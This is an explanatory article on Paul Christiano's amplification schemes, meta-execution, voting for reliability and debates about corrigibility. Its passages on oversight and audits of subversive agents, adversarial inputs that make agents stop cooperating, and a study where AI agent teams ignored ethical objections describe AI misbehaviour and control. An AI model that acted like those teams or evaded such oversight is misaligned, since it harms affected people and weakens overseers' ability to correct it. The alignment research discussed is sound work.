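# Paul Christiano's capability, reliability and security amplification schemes

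## What the amplification schemes are for

In October 2016, Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, posed three linked problems in AI alignment, the field that tries to build AI systems that do what people want: capability amplification, reliability amplification and security amplification. Each asks how to combine many copies of a weak but well-behaved AI system into a group that improves on any single copy. Capability amplification aims for a group that can do more, reliability amplification for one that fails at random less often, and security amplification for one that is harder to push into bad behaviour with a carefully chosen input. Developers would then use the slow group to train a fast new system, build another group from copies of that system, and repeat. If every step went right, the result would be an AI far beyond human ability that still cooperated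 with its users. In his posts, Christiano defines the problems, proposes mechanisms and argues that they might work, but he gives few proofs.

### Defining "better" and leaving "good" alone

Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016, reposted in 2019) starts from the problem of choosing a training target for an AI system that is meant to exceed human abilities. Imitating people is too weak a goal for such a system. Rewarding actions that look good to people is risky, because a capable system may find actions that look good but are bad. A simple goal, such as minimising the chance that a bridge falls down, leaves out almost everything else people care about, and writing all of that down would be a massive project. Many important consequences also take years or decades to arrive, too late to serve as a training signal.

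Christiano thought the most plausible alternative was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from their behavior. But he thought it left hard philosophical problems unsolved and would probably still need something like amplification.

So he proposed to define a step that turns one policy into a better one, without defining what makes a policy good. A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. To amplify a policy A, a person takes the input A would receive and works on it for a fixed amount of time, consulting A as often as the time allows and using any other available tools. The person's output is the output of the amplified policy, A⁺.

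Christiano's example is the question of whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, which A cannot answer. The person has twenty seconds and starts by asking A an easier question, how to quantify solubility in water. A replies that one measures how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar (2 kilograms), and answers that sugar is about six times more soluble. A supplied every fact in that answer, but the person supplied the plan A lacked, which was to break the question into three parts and compare the results.

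Calling one policy "better" than another still requires people to judge which they would be happier with in the situations they expect to meet. This is easier than fully stating human goals, and Christiano pointed to two further advantages over building a good AI from scratch. The builder already has a slightly weaker policy that behaves well, and the improved policy may be very slow, taking up to a day where A takes a second. But he was unsure how much these advantages would help, and acknowledged that the problem might be the original one restated.

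Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented on the reposted text that starting with a weaker policy does not help by itself. Someone who could efficiently amplify any weak policy could start with a randomly initialized neural network and repeat the step until the whole problem was solved, so the step must be as hard as the whole problem. Shah thought the extra time and computation were more likely to help, as was a much stronger starting point, such as a person answering short questions. Shah seems right, so the case for amplification depends mostly on what many copies working slowly can achieve that one copy working quickly cannot.

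### The loop and what it costs

A single amplification does not get far, so Christiano put it inside a loop. The loop can start from the trivial policy, written ∅, which does nothing whatever it observes. Amplifying ∅ gives a person a day and a useless assistant, so ∅⁺ is simply what the person can do from scratch in a day. Developers then train a fast agent, A₁, using that slow process as the teacher. This training step is distillation. Next the person gets a day with A₁ as the assistant, which gives A₁⁺, and A₁⁺ becomes the teacher for A₂. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critical post by another writer, puts the whole procedure on one line:

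A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

Here H is the human, who takes part in every round.

Amplifying A⁺ directly, without the training step, would take too long. With Christiano's figures of one second for A and one day for A⁺, A⁺ can make at most 86,400 calls to A in sequence. If a second amplification made 86,400 sequential calls to A⁺, at a day each, it would take about 237 years to answer. A third would take about 20 million years. Running copies in parallel shortens the wait when the questions don't depend on each other's answers, but the total computation still multiplies with every round. Distillation prevents this by producing a fast agent before each new amplification. If A₁ and A₂ each answer in a second, A₁⁺ and A₂⁺ each take a day.

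In the slide talk *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) gave another reason that speed matters. An aligned system has to be nearly as efficient as the unaligned system that developers could otherwise build. If it is much less efficient, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned AI gains influence.

The fast agent produced by distillation does not match its teacher. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which another writer compiled and Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, says the new agent should be stronger than A but much weaker than the amplified A. This gap is useful because a stronger teacher can examine the new agent's plans and recognise a subversive one. According to the FAQ, the new agent starts by copying the last group, but, contrary to a common reading, most of the assurance that it is aligned is supposed to come from a teacher that rewards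 it, questions it about its reasons, and audits it in depth at random. The loop therefore also needs solutions to two separate problems: informed oversight, which means giving the teacher enough insight into the new agent's reasoning to judge it, and worst-case training, which means making the agent behave acceptably even on rare inputs.

Without distillation, and with no limit on time, the loop would approach a definite endpoint. ∅⁺ is a computation that calls only on H, the human with the human's tools. ∅⁺⁺ calls on H and ∅⁺, so it too ultimately relies only on H, and the same holds at every later stage. Christiano stated, without proof, that under some simple assumptions the sequence converges to a policy very similar to HCH. HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealised human who can put questions to copies of the same human, who can do likewise, without end. Nobody could run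 the endpoint, but any task beyond it is also beyond every system the loop could produce.

Each round is meant to preserve corrigibility. A corrigible agent is honest and cooperative towards its user and leaves the user able to correct it. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano describes a corrigible agent in a text conversation as one that is honest, volunteers helpful information and follows the other person's instructions. This requires less than a full grasp of human values, since an agent can know very little about what people want and still predict that they would object to manipulation. According to the FAQ, Christiano has strong intuitions that corrigibility has a simple core which people can teach and that a somewhat corrigible agent will tend to become more so, and he would be far more pessimistic about the whole agenda if these intuitions proved wrong.

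### Three ways for the loop to go wrong

The group may gain too little ability over a single copy. Distillation loses some ability in each round, so the loop stalls unless amplification adds more than distillation loses. The loop could also improve for a while and then stop below the level needed. Capability amplification is the problem of making the gain large enough. Christiano calls a policy reachable from a given starting policy if some series of amplifications produces it. His main proposed mechanism is meta-execution, which splits a decision among many copies that each see a few short messages and never the whole problem.

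Amplification also has to preserve good behaviour, and a group can behave badly even when every member behaves well. In the FAQ's example, a user wants to increase YouTube's revenue, and one group of agents proposes the subgoal of increasing views. Another group, which does not know what the views are for, pursues the subgoal competently by counting every view three times. No agent is malicious or broken. This also counts as a failure of capability amplification, because Christiano asks for a stronger policy that still behaves well. The FAQ lists preserving alignment through amplification as an open problem.

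Random failures can also accumulate. Suppose each call to A has a one-in-a-million chance of returning a seriously bad reply, the failures are independent, and one bad reply is enough to spoil the final answer. A group that makes 86,400 calls then fails about 8 per cent of the time. If the next agent inherits that failure rate and a group calls it 86,400 times, that group is almost certain to fail. This model is pessimistic, since real groups might tolerate some bad replies, but it shows how quickly a tiny error rate can grow. Reliability amplification is the problem of bringing the rate back down, and the natural tool is a vote among several copies of the agent.

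A vote helps only when the copies fail at different times. Some inputs, such as a threat or a persuasive but wrong argument, may make all the copies fail at once, and then asking a thousand copies is no better than asking one. Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating. Security amplification is the problem of combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. He expected the same mechanism to work for both capability and security, but expected reliability to need a quite different one.

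### From ALBA to the Alignment Forum

These problems grew out of ALBA, an earlier and more explicit proposal for training an aligned reinforcement learner, a system that learns from rewards. Christiano published code for it on GitHub in a repository named *alba*. In the notes, he describes the system as theoretical and explains that he wrote it in code to be precise about how the pieces fit together. Given a human H, the main function is supposed to return an agent that is aligned with H and much smarter than H. It cannot do this yet because the code has a placeholder where a powerful learning algorithm should go. A second version does run, but it replaces the learning algorithm with a simple memory that stores what the human did and asks the human again whenever something new comes up.

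Amplification is one component of this program. The notes define it as meta-execution applied to HCH, with the agent A in the human's place. By late October 2016, Christiano had added voting among copies just before that step. The learning algorithm does the distilling. Christiano wrote that the design had "a number of deal-breaking problems" and definitely would not be aligned if used with powerful AI. He wrote that either later work would fix the problems or it would become clear that ALBA could not work.

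Christiano published the posts on his Medium blog about AI control in October 2016. The one on capability amplification is dated 2 October, the one on reliability 20 October and the one on security 26 October. His post on meta-execution dates from October or November, since *My recent posts*, his roundup of a single month's posts, covers it together with the reliability and security posts. He called meta-execution his "current leading contender" for both security and capability amplification and added that it was "totally unclear" how well it could work.

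Some of his earlier writing also appeared on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles whose pages the Alignment Forum now hosts. The index, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, lists 41 pages and gives Medium as their source. It was last edited on 2 February 2016, eight months before the first amplification post, so it probably never included the four posts.

By 2018 Christiano had moved to OpenAI and the loop had become a training method. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, named it iterated amplification and presented it as a way to build a training signal for hard tasks out of solutions to easier ones. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) reports tests on five toy problems, including finding the shortest path between two points on a graph. The researchers knew direct solutions to all five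 but withheld them. The system learned only from small steps, such as joining two paths into a longer one, and did about as well as a system trained on the correct answers. This is evidence that the loop can build a skill from small steps without anyone demonstrating the whole skill, but it applies only to capability and to problems already known to break into pieces. A simple algorithm played the human's part, so the tests don't show how well a person could divide up a messy question. They also did not address corrigibility or attacks.

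The Alignment Forum began republishing the older posts in the same month, as part of *Iterated Amplification* (2018), a sequence that Christiano curated. *Capability amplification* reappeared on 20 January 2019, and the other three were due by 8 February. The sequence lists capability amplification under work that still needs doing, and reliability amplification, security amplification and meta-execution under possible approaches. The republished text kept the original judgment that capability amplification was "unlikely to be a good research direction for machine learning researchers". This greatly surprised one reader, Liam Donovan, because the sequence had led him to expect the opposite.

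## Capability amplification and meta-execution

### Reachability and obstructions

Christiano judged an amplification procedure by the policies it can eventually produce. Let 𝒜 be the class of policies that developers can run efficiently, such as everything a ten-layer neural network can compute. A ⪰ B means that people would be at least as happy with A as with B in every situation they expect to meet, and A⁺ is the policy produced by amplifying A. A policy C in 𝒜 is reachable from A if there is a chain A, B₁, B₂, …, C, with every intermediate policy in 𝒜, such that A⁺ ⪰ B₁, B₁⁺ ⪰ B₂, and so on up to C. Ideally every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from ∅, the policy that does nothing.

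Christiano also described the chain in words, requiring each policy to be "no better than" the amplification of the previous one. Rohin Shah pointed out that ⪰ looks like a partial order, in which some pairs of policies have no ranking. If A⁺ is better at medicine and B is better at law, then B is no better than A⁺, but A⁺ is not at least as good as B either. Christiano's wording would therefore let the chain include policies with skills that amplification never produced. Shah proposed saying instead that the amplification of each policy is at least as good as the next policy, which agrees with the formal definition.

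The definition allows a step down after every amplification, from A⁺ to any policy in 𝒜 that A⁺ matches. Chris Leong, another reader, objected that a worse policy may amplify better than a better one, so reaching C may require stepping down to a weak policy that happens to make a good assistant. Christiano gave no way to find such a policy, and Leong doubted that a tractable method exists. A third reader, Hoagy, added that the number of candidates is exponential. In the actual loop, the next policy is whatever training produces, and nobody searches for the best intermediate one. A policy can therefore count as reachable even if no developer could find the steps that lead to it.

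An obstruction splits 𝒜 into a lower set 𝓛 and an upper set 𝓗, such that no policy in 𝓛 amplifies to something at least as good as any policy in 𝓗. Christiano called this the dual of reachability, because every policy unreachable from ∅ gives rise to an obstruction. In that obstruction, 𝓛 contains ∅ and everything reachable from it, and 𝓗 contains the rest. If some B in 𝓛 had an amplification at least as good as some C in 𝓗, then C would be reachable and would belong in 𝓛, which is a contradiction. Christiano wanted research to produce both a procedure that reaches many policies and a matching obstruction showing that it can reach no more.

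Christiano calls the HCH-like endpoint of repeated amplification Ω. He described the conditions for reaching it only as "some simple ergodicity assumptions", which presumably mean that the starting policy matters less with each round. These assumptions can fail. If the person always asks the assistant the original question and reports the opposite answer, the result flips every round and never settles. If the person just repeats the assistant's answer, the starting policy never changes.

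Ω also suggests a practical test. Every amplification procedure describes a way for copies of H, the human with a day to work, to collaborate. Designing such a collaboration is easier than designing a procedure that converges to Ω. So if we can't find a way for many people to do a task by working for a day each, we can't design an amplification that reaches a policy able to do it. Finding a way wouldn't prove that amplification can reach such a policy, since training could still lose the skill along the way.

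### A function nobody can read in time

Christiano demonstrated one obstruction to capability amplification. Suppose a person's brain stores a random function f that assigns 0 or 1 to every finite string of bits. The only way to learn the value of f for a string is to read the string to the person, one bit per second, and hear the answer. If the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, the person can take in at most N bits.

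Let 𝓛 contain every policy that someone could build from a lookup device for f that works on strings of up to N bits. Amplifying a policy in 𝓛 uses calls to that policy and N seconds of the person's time. The device can replace both, so the amplified policy is also in 𝓛. Because f is random, its values on strings of up to N bits give no information about its value on a string of N + 1 bits. With N = 3, the procedure can find f(101), but no number of rounds will let it find f(1011).

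How much this matters depends on what f encodes. If it is noise, we lose nothing, since any other random bits would do. If it holds facts about the person's values, Christiano thought the loss tolerable. An agent could still know that people don't want anything terrible to happen, want to stay in control, and don't want their agent to fall behind its competitors. It could learn the finer points later. One commenter objected that an agent with a crude idea of "terrible" might do catastrophic harm before it learned them, because computers think faster than people and formal control might not be enough. In Christiano's worst case, f encodes how to act effectively, for example how to make accurate predictions, and an agent that has f may outcompete every agent the loop can reach.

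### How meta-execution works

Christiano built up to his proposal through simpler schemes. In the simplest, one copy of A writes a hint and another copy uses it to respond. In the next, a leader creates helpers and questions them. Then the helpers can create their own helpers. In the last scheme, all of them share a large memory and send each other pointers into it. Meta-execution is essentially a formal version of this last scheme.

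Meta-execution's basic object is a message, a short text that may contain pointers to other messages or to agents. An agent that reads "Is [green] longer than [blue]?" sees the words and the two labels but not what the labels point to. Since messages can point to further messages, a tree of short messages can represent an object of any size. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by Ought, a nonprofit that tried out these ideas with people, gives the example of a novel stored as messages that each contain one sentence and a pointer to the rest.

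A run starts with the question "What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" A copy of A sees only that message and has four possible moves. It can see what a pointer refers to, create a new agent and receive a pointer to it, ask an agent something and see the answer, or reply, which ends its work and returns a message to whoever asked.

In Ought's arithmetic example, an agent multiplying 351 by 5,019 asks one helper for 300 × 5,019 and another for 50 × 5,019. It gets back 1,505,700 and 250,950, has a third helper add these to 5,019, and replies 1,761,669. A helper can also use pointers to pass along numbers it has never seen. For example, it might ask another helper to check whether the number behind a pointer equals 1.

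In the tree of questions described so far, each agent reads its own question. Meta-execution adds a level of indirection by having the whole group choose each agent's next move. The agent's question sits behind pointers, split into words and the words into letters, so no copy has to read the full question.

Nothing in the system changes once it exists. An agent that sorts a list returns a pointer to a new list, and the old pointer still leads to the unsorted one. Agents don't change either. When A answers a question, the system keeps the original A and adds A′, which remembers the exchange. Later messages can go to either one.

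Each run also has a budget, for instance 10⁹ operations. Looking at an object or sending a message uses one operation. An agent that asks a question gives the recipient part of its budget, and the recipient may return what it does not use. An agent that runs out has to reply at once, though it can reply by asking for more.

The group's final answer is itself a message, which may be a complicated set of pointers, and the system has to turn it into an action. It first asks which string to output, and then which state the agent should end up in. For the string, it asks for the first character and then for the remainder. It can get each character's numerical code through yes/no questions. For example, the letter R has the code 82. The system asks whether the number is even, halves it, rounding down, and repeats until the number is zero. The answers are yes, no, yes, yes, no, yes, no, which together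 identify 82 exactly. If a reply is neither yes nor no, the system asks again.

Christiano thought the design had to be functional, meaning that computation never modifies existing data. If agents could edit shared memory, each would need to know what every other agent expected to find there. Those expectations differ from program to program, and developers would have to build the right ones into the agent from the start. In a functional system, an agent only has to give whoever asked an accurate and helpful answer. Christiano knew of no comparably simple alternative.

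The drawback is that every agent serves its immediate questioner, who may not know what the answer is for. Ought considered a command that would turn the whole tree of questions into data that agents could inspect, for example by asking whether any part of the computation searched through more than a million options. But Ought suspected a bootstrapping problem, since a group that cannot yet solve hard problems in small pieces may also be unable to understand a huge computation in small pieces.

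### Can a group understand what no member understands?

Recursion and pointers are enough to run any computer program. Each agent could carry out one step of a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, and see only the current symbol. But agents who only follow these mechanical steps add none of their own judgment, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, criticised the scheme on this point.

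Yudkowsky (2018) began *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* with a premise that Christiano accepts: a system of aligned parts need not be aligned. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. Kind people could likewise each perform one step of a harmful program without ever knowing they were doing so. Yudkowsky's second premise is that an agent's good intentions can guide only what the agent understands.

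Yudkowsky then described agents that each live for one day, starting with arithmetic and able to understand algebra by the evening. Together they have to invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses information about second derivatives without writing them all out. He chose it because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would explain it well enough for someone to build it. No agent lives long enough to understand it. So if the group succeeds, Yudkowsky argued, the understanding is in a program that the agents run without understanding it, and their good intentions don't control what the program does.

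In 2016 Christiano had posed much the same puzzle. He imagined copies of a person who has never learned calculus, each working for one day, and asked how they could write a very good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps no copy could come to understand the theory from anything it read in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread over many copies, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. He said this sounded like a hard problem and offered no solution. His puzzle is only about whether the copies could write the book, while in Yudkowsky's version the group could succeed and still be dangerous.

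Christiano replied that he does not infer the alignment of the group from the alignment of its members. He thinks misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, meaning processes that select for results their designers don't want. His plan is to start with weak agents that don't select for such results, combine them without introducing a process that does, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could still end up running a misaligned optimizer, which would put everyone "back to square one". He said it was an empirical question whether hard thinking can be split into pieces without such an optimizer. Christiano's reply describes what would have to go right but gives no reason to expect it, and he later described it as a goal.

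In the comments under the post, one reader doubted that short-lived scientists could do a year's work on uploading a human brain without becoming "human transistors". Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists working a week each, one after another, could really not match one scientist working for a year. The commenter conceded this, since a week leaves time to learn a summary of earlier work and add to it, but still thought that ten million scientists with ten minutes each, or about 190 years of work in total, could not safely replace a single scientist with a week. On this view, the critical factor is how long each agent can think, which meta-execution severely limits by showing each agent only a few short messages.

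Christiano answered that a group can also distribute the knowledge. One person can hold constraint A, another constraint B, and a third can reason about the theory that satisfies both. He claimed that people can always distribute formal knowledge such as calculus this way, and that intuition only makes the knowledge faster to use. But he saw that this brings back the alignment problem, because agents who manipulate symbols may not notice that a hypothesis they are using is itself an optimizer. He hoped that agents could also check for this by splitting the work into small tasks.

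Christiano accepted one limit, which he credited to Wei Dai, another participant in these debates. A person's brain may store a skill in a form that works only on the inputs the person trained on, such as a whole scientific hypothesis held in mind at once. This is a more realistic version of the random function case. Agents who see only fragments of the input cannot use the skill and must rebuild it. Christiano thought the real question was whether people who had never acquired the skill could still rebuild it.

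He expected good demonstrations with people within one or two years. Two years later, a reader asked whether they had appeared. The reply in the thread was "I think not", with a claim of reasonable progress on easier questions.

### What the experiments found

In one of the five toy problems that Christiano and colleagues used in 2018, the system had to apply a shuffle of 64 items up to 63 times. It split the question of where six shuffles send an item into two: where three shuffles send it, and where three more send the result. The part that chose these subquestions never received the whole shuffle, much as a meta-execution agent never receives the whole input. Learning to split the five problems took between 6,000 and 24,000 example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

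Ought tried splitting problems among people using Relay, an app in which participants took turns on a shared workspace with a strict time limit, such as ten minutes each (Ought, 2018). In *solving math problems by relay*, a participant recalled that one problem about primes had an obvious separate piece, a fast primality test, that someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. But the groups did not find the maths problems easy, and the organisers could not tell whether this was because of the problems, the teams or the software.

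In a more controlled trial by Ought (2020), an expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, supported by subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Judges then rated single steps of the argument without seeing the others, and a claim passed only if every step did. Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments. Accuracy was 55 per cent when judges saw only the claim, 65 per cent with quotations, and 69 per cent with subclaims as well. In that last condition, 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones passed.

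The gain depends on pass marks that the researchers chose after seeing the results, and other reasonable settings gave 59 or 55 per cent. The mistakes are more informative than the score. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The review made clear in several places that they were older, but no short quotation could show it. Splitting should fail in cases like this, where the meaning depends on the whole text.

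Language models now do something close to meta-execution. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that gives a model the length of a long input, a short excerpt from its start and a handle that works like a pointer to the text, instead of the full text. The model then writes code that splits the text and calls a language model on the pieces. At depth 0, the code cannot call a model. At depth 1, it can call an ordinary model, and at greater depths the called models can split their own pieces again. The table shows scores out of 100 on two tests. OOLONG requires labelling nearly every line of a long text and adding up the labels, and OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing nearly every pair of entries.

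| Setting | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5 went from almost nothing to 76 on the pairs test, even though the calls went to the smaller GPT-5-mini. More than half of that gain came from code alone, without any model calling another. Qwen3-Coder did worse on both tests at depths 2 and 3 than at depth 1. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its frequent programming errors, which spread through the calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with two other models, also reports redundant calls and broken output from too much recursion.

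In another of their tests, on long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7 alone, 50.6 when it split the problems itself, and 65.6 when the researchers told it how to split them. In mathematics it scored 26.0 alone, 5.6 with its own splits, and 32.0 with the researchers' instructions. Splitting a problem badly was much worse than not splitting it, and people had to supply the good splits. These tests bear on Christiano's question because they are good evidence that a group of copies can do more than a single copy when the task has separable parts. They don't test the relativity textbook case, since GPT-5 already knows calculus. They also measure only correct answers, and Zhang and colleagues say that guardrails for such systems remain highly underexplored.

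*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* gives a reason to expect alignment problems when a task is split among agents. An agent assigned to drive someone to a meeting, for example, may need to know whether it can run over a pigeon. That depends on whether the pigeon is common or the last of its species, and on how much the meeting matters. Giving every agent the full context would defeat the purpose of splitting the task.

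*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) found a similar failure in practice. The study compared single Claude Opus 4.1 agents with teams built from the same model. Ten of the twelve tasks were consulting briefs based on conduct that US regulators had alleged to be unlawful. The other two were software projects in which harmful choices improved results. The teams served the business goals better but behaved less ethically. Human raters gave the teams' consulting proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering ethics. When agents with a wider view raised concerns, others ignored them and dropped them from later emails.

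The result supports Yudkowsky's first premise, but the size of the gap depended on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the difference in ethics scores shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 on the consulting tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 on a hospital treatment task, but stayed at 0.142 on a news recommendation task. GPT models showed a difference in only some scenarios. This variation fits Christiano's view that the question is empirical. But these were business teams with assigned roles, and any member could probably have understood the whole plan if shown it. The experiments did not test Yudkowsky's harder case, in which a group works out something none of its members can follow.

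## Reliability amplification: making random failures rarer

Combining agents makes a group more capable but also gives it more chances to fail. Suppose a group makes ten decisions, each with a 1 per cent chance of going badly wrong, and one bad decision spoils the result. If the failures are independent, the group fails 9.6 per cent of the time. Christiano warned that over several rounds of amplification, the failure probability could quickly approach 1 even if it started exponentially small.

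A way of combining agents without losing reliability would remove the need for a separate step to restore it, but Christiano thought such a method strictly harder to find. The need for this step depends on how the next agent learns. An agent that imitates the group also copies its failures. An agent that learns only from rewards is less affected by these failures, because a supervisor who fails 1 per cent of the time shifts the average reward by only about 0.01, so the agent should still avoid very bad actions. Christiano thought such an agent might still need the step if its training was imprecise.

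### What counts as a random failure

Christiano treats each agent as a random draw from A, a distribution over policies. A is ε-close to a benign policy if some benign distribution lies within total variation distance ε of it, meaning that the probabilities the two distributions give to any event differ by at most ε. He also interprets this as a mixture in which a draw yields a good policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one with probability ε. The task is to use many draws from A to implement an A⁺ that is δ-close to a benign policy of similar ability, with δ much smaller than ε.

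One reader of the reposted text found this odd because they expected an agent to fail in response to particular questions. Christiano replied that a benign policy has to be benign on every input. A policy that fails on a few inputs is a problem for security amplification, so reliability amplification deals only with the chance that a random draw is bad. In a later discussion, he gave a model's internal randomness as one source of such failures, and said he expected it to leave a trained model with some chance of behaving badly on any input.

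Training could be another source of random failure. If a training run goes wrong, every copy of the resulting network is bad, so a vote among three copies leaves the failure probability ε unchanged. Three independent draws would require three separate training runs.

### A vote among three agents

Christiano saw one natural approach and was not sure what else to try if every version of it failed. For each decision, the scheme draws three agents and lets them talk. Each agent proposes an action, and then they hold an approval vote in which each can approve any number of the three proposals. The scheme picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. If two good agents recognise each other's proposals as good and reject a bad one, the good proposals get at least two approvals each and the bad one gets at most one. If the agents can't tell the proposals apart, the choice is left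 to chance.

With ε at 1 per cent, the group contains exactly one bad agent 2.94 per cent of the time and two or three bad agents 0.03 per cent of the time. If bad agents always win when they are the majority, and a lone bad agent wins with probability q, the group fails with a probability of roughly 3εq + 3ε². If a lone bad agent never wins, the group fails about 0.03 per cent of the time. If it wins one time in ten, the group fails about 0.32 per cent of the time. If the choice is random, q is one third and voting does not reduce the failure rate.

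Christiano hoped that good agents would only need to do somewhat better than chance, because developers can repeat the procedure. At q = 0.1, a second round in which each voter is a group of three lowers the failure rate to about 0.10 per cent. This assumes that the good agents spot bad proposals as well in the second round as in the first.

Most work takes a series of decisions, and voting on each one separately is not enough. Suppose three good agents have to write a long program, and each proposes a first file based on a different sensible design. Once the vote has picked a file, only the agent that proposed it knows the design behind it. If that agent fails later, the other two can't take over, so the group depends on one agent again.

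The design in this example is private state, information an agent carries from one decision to the next without putting it in its output. Christiano's solution relies on the strong assumption that, for any private state one agent could produce, the group can jointly produce a consensus state that serves the same purpose. It would also be enough for each pair to reach a consensus, as long as the third agent could arbitrate after a failure. He gave no argument that agents can do this. They could probably share a written design, but a hunch about which approach will work is harder to communicate.

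### Why three computers have it easier

Engineers have long protected computers from faults by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. This triples the computation and cuts the error rate from ε to about 3ε². Christiano noted three reasons why this method is harder to use with agents.

Machines that do a calculation properly agree because it has only one correct result, but agents may have many good answers to choose from. In Christiano's example, each agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. Three agents then give three different answers 97 per cent of the time, so no answer has a majority. If agents with good answers can't agree, there may be no way to identify the bad answer, and the error rate stays at 1 per cent. Christiano concluded that reliability amplification is impossible without some assumption that good agents can reach a consensus.

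The agents also need roughly equal abilities, because a bad agent, unlike a faulty computer, might argue for its answer. If two people deliberate with a malicious superintelligence, it will probably have far more influence than they do. Even if it can't get its own proposal adopted, it can vote for whichever of theirs has a flaw they have missed. At least one of the three agents is bad with probability close to 3ε, so a much cleverer bad agent could make the group less reliable than a single agent. When abilities are equal, the good agents can offset its influence by favouring the better proposal.

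Finally, each agent needs time to criticise the other proposals and defend its own, which leaves less time to think about the action. Christiano did not know whether the scheme could make up for this loss.

### When two steps forward beat one step back

The vote therefore costs some capability, just as capability amplification costs some reliability. Christiano worked out when alternating them gives a net gain in both. Let a reliability step divide the failure probability by R and lower capability by Δ. Let a capability step multiply the failure probability by R′ and raise capability by Δ′. After n capability steps and m reliability steps, capability has changed by nΔ′ − mΔ, and the failure probability has changed by a factor of R′ⁿ/Rᵐ. For capability to rise while the failure probability falls, the ratio of steps has to satisfy

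Δ/Δ′ < n/m < log R/log R′

Such a ratio exists exactly when the left side is smaller than the right side, which rearranges to Christiano's condition:

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R

To raise capability without losing reliability, the capability gained per unit of reliability lost must exceed the capability lost per unit of reliability regained. If R′ = 3, R = 10, and Δ = Δ′ = 1, each capability step adds one unit of capability and triples the failure probability, while each reliability step removes one unit of capability and divides the failure probability by 10. Three capability steps and two reliability steps then add one unit of capability overall and multiply the failure probability by 0.27. If R = 2 instead, no combination of steps raises capability without also raising the failure probability.

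The earlier figures give a harder case. Ten decisions raised the failure rate from 1 to 9.6 per cent, so R′ is about 9.6. If a lone bad agent wins a vote one time in ten, R is about 3.1. Each capability step would then have to add about twice as much capability as each vote removes.

Voting helps much more if a lone bad agent never wins. The failure rate then falls from ε to about 3ε², so R is about 1/(3ε) and grows as failures become rarer. At one failure in a million, R is over 300,000. If a capability step multiplies failures by no more than a constant, a low enough starting ε almost guarantees a net gain. Christiano expected the less favourable case, where each vote divides the failure rate by a constant, and called the condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing".

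The failure rate also has a lower limit because the person in the loop sometimes makes mistakes and training can introduce new errors. If training produces a bad agent once in 10,000 runs, a more reliable teacher cannot reduce the failure rate below that.

### Copies that fail together

All these gains depend on the agents failing independently. If an input makes each agent fail 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three fails about 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. Two agents can have the same average failure rate even though voting helps with one and hurts with the other. If an agent fails on a random 1 per cent of occasions, a majority of three lowers the rate to 0.03 per cent. If an agent fails 60 per cent of the time on one question in sixty, and never on the others, its average is also 1 per cent, but a majority of three raises it to 1.08 per cent.

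A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) distinguishes these cases. If shared causes of error never push the voters below even odds of being right, the majority vote still converges on the truth as more copies vote, only more slowly. The majority gets any situation that does push them below even odds wrong, however many copies vote.

Copies can also share a mistake that none of them can detect. In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. His announcement, *Prize for probable problems*, listed obstacles that might make the approach fail, including errors that amplification makes worse. In a comment on the announcement, a critic writing as lucarade granted that voting removes any error an aligned agent can identify. But lucarade argued that an error the agents can't identify passes the vote, appears in thousands of copies in the next group, and then enters the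 next agent's training in many different forms.

Lucarade expected such errors because each new agent sees only corrigible behaviour and has to guess the idea behind it. The guess will be slightly off, and the next vote will keep agents close to that guess instead of the original. The person in the loop can't check everything either, since a group whose every output a person can verify can't go far beyond that person. Lucarade did not show that the errors would add up, and they might not if Christiano is right that a somewhat corrigible agent tends to become more so. But the scheme does have a real gap, because voting only measures whether the current agents agree with each other and doesn't compare them with any other standard.

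### Votes among language models

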